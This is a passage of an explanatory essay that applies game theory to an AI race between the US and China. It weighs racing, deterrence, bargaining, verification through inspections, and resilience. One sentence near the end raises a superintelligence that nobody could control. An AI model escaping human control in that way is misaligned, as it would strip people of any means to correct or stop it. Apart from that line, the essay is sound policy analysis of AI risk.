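| Chance of disaster if anyone races | Restraint pays if the chance that the rival restrains is | Each state's average if both race |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Never high enough; even certainty gives only a tie | 0 |
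| 10% | Above 50% | −1 |
| 20% | Above 25% | −3 |

At 5%, each state would get 3 points instead of 0 if both restrained, but neither gains by choosing restraint on its own. At 10% or 20%, each would restrain if it trusted the other enough. But if each is sure the other will race, both race, however dangerous racing is.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a more elaborate model to explain why fear alone may not prevent an AI race, even though it helped prevent nuclear war. Suppose a nuclear first strike has a 10% chance of disarming the enemy, and the attacker loses 100 points if it fails. Ignoring other losses, striking is worthwhile only if success is worth more than 900 points. A country that doesn't strike stays safe, but in the AI model, if a country waits, its rival may still win or cause a disaster that hits both countries.

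### How verification changes the answer

Inspections can give a state better grounds for trusting a rival. Suppose a state thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is restraining, and a 10% chance of disaster if anyone races. Restraint is the better choice only if the chance that the rival is restraining is above 50%, so the state races. Now suppose inspectors would catch a racing rival half the time and never accuse an innocent one. If they find nothing, the chance that the rival is restraining rises to about 57%, and restraint becomes the better choice. If they find a violation, the state knows it has to respond.

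Inspections also make cheating less attractive. Suppose a state has a 50% chance of catching a lone racer early enough to join the race, in which case both get 1 point. The cheat's average falls from 4 points to 2.5, before counting the risk of disaster, and the other state's rises from 0 to 0.5. With a 5% chance of disaster, restraint is now the better choice if the rival is more than 25% likely to show restraint, whereas without inspections it never was. The rival can make the same calculation, which is another reason to expect it to show restraint.

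Both effects are much weaker if the rival would probably cheat at a hidden site.

### What the game leaves out

The game treats each country as a single player, but American companies race one another. Suppose the US government promises restraint, and each of five companies independently has a 90% chance of complying. The chance that all five comply is 59%. If each company's chance is 80%, the chance that all five comply falls to 33%. China would have reason to doubt the promise even if it fully trusted the president. A government that wants to bargain therefore needs some control over its companies, through licensing, inspections or other binding measures.

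The points also depend on what a state expects the winner to do. If it fears that losing would mean subjugation, it might score −10 instead of 0 for holding back alone. With a 20% chance of disaster, it would then need to be about 79% sure that its rival will also hold back, up from 25%, for restraint to be worthwhile. A credible promise not to use AI to overthrow a rival's government could reduce that fear, but it would be hard to enforce after one side had won.

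The two sides may also disagree about the danger. If Washington puts the chance of disaster at 5%, Beijing puts it at 20%, and there are no inspections, Washington races, and Beijing, expecting this, races too. Sharing evidence about accidents could therefore help bargaining even if it produced no agreement on limits. In reality, the danger also depends on how fast the states race, and two hurried competitors are probably more dangerous than one with a comfortable lead.

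States deal with each other repeatedly, which helps them cooperate. They can begin with a modest limit and tighten it if the other side complies. But this approach is much less useful if one successful breach would decide the contest.

### Which strategy, and in what combination?

The choice depends mostly on beliefs about the danger, the lead and how far a state can trust or check its rival.

| Question | Favours racing | Favours deterrence | Favours bargaining |
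|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is a disaster? | Unlikely if the leader is careful | Likely if the rival continues | Likely whoever races |
| How secure is the lead? | Large and lasting | The rival could suddenly pull far ahead | Small or temporary |
| Can the state trust or check its rival? | Hardly at all | It can see enough to detect a bid for dominance, but has little trust | Well enough to notice cheating in time |
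| What does it fear most? | Living under the rival's power | The rival gaining sole control | An accident or a war |

A government can combine racing, deterrence and bargaining. Chip controls, for example, could support bargaining, because export licences create records of where chips go and Washington could offer easier licences in return for inspections. This opportunity may not last, because the United States will lose both the records and the leverage if China learns to make enough advanced chips itself.

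Deterrence can interfere with bargaining. A state that threatens to bomb its rival's data centres gives the rival a reason to hide them, which makes a later treaty harder to verify. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will lead to inspections. It might if both governments feel equally exposed, but a government that thinks it can conceal its projects has less reason to agree to inspections.

Resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from attacks and accidents, is useful under all three strategies. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend building resilience instead of trying to win the race or slow it. A country with secure hospitals and power grids loses less if a rival gets ahead, so it has less reason to panic. RAND also suggests that even a modest advantage in resilience could let a country that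 loses the race to advanced AI pull ahead later. But resilience would offer little protection against a superintelligence that nobody could control.

Delaney also finds research on verification and on making AI reliably do what people intend worthwhile, whether or not one supports MAIM. Verification research gives governments a chance to agree on limits if they later decide they need them. Research on reliability would make racing less dangerous and shorten any pause that a treaty required. The case for funding both doesn't depend on knowing now whether the chance of disaster is 5% or 20%. Both take years, so a government that waits for a clear warning before funding them may start too late.
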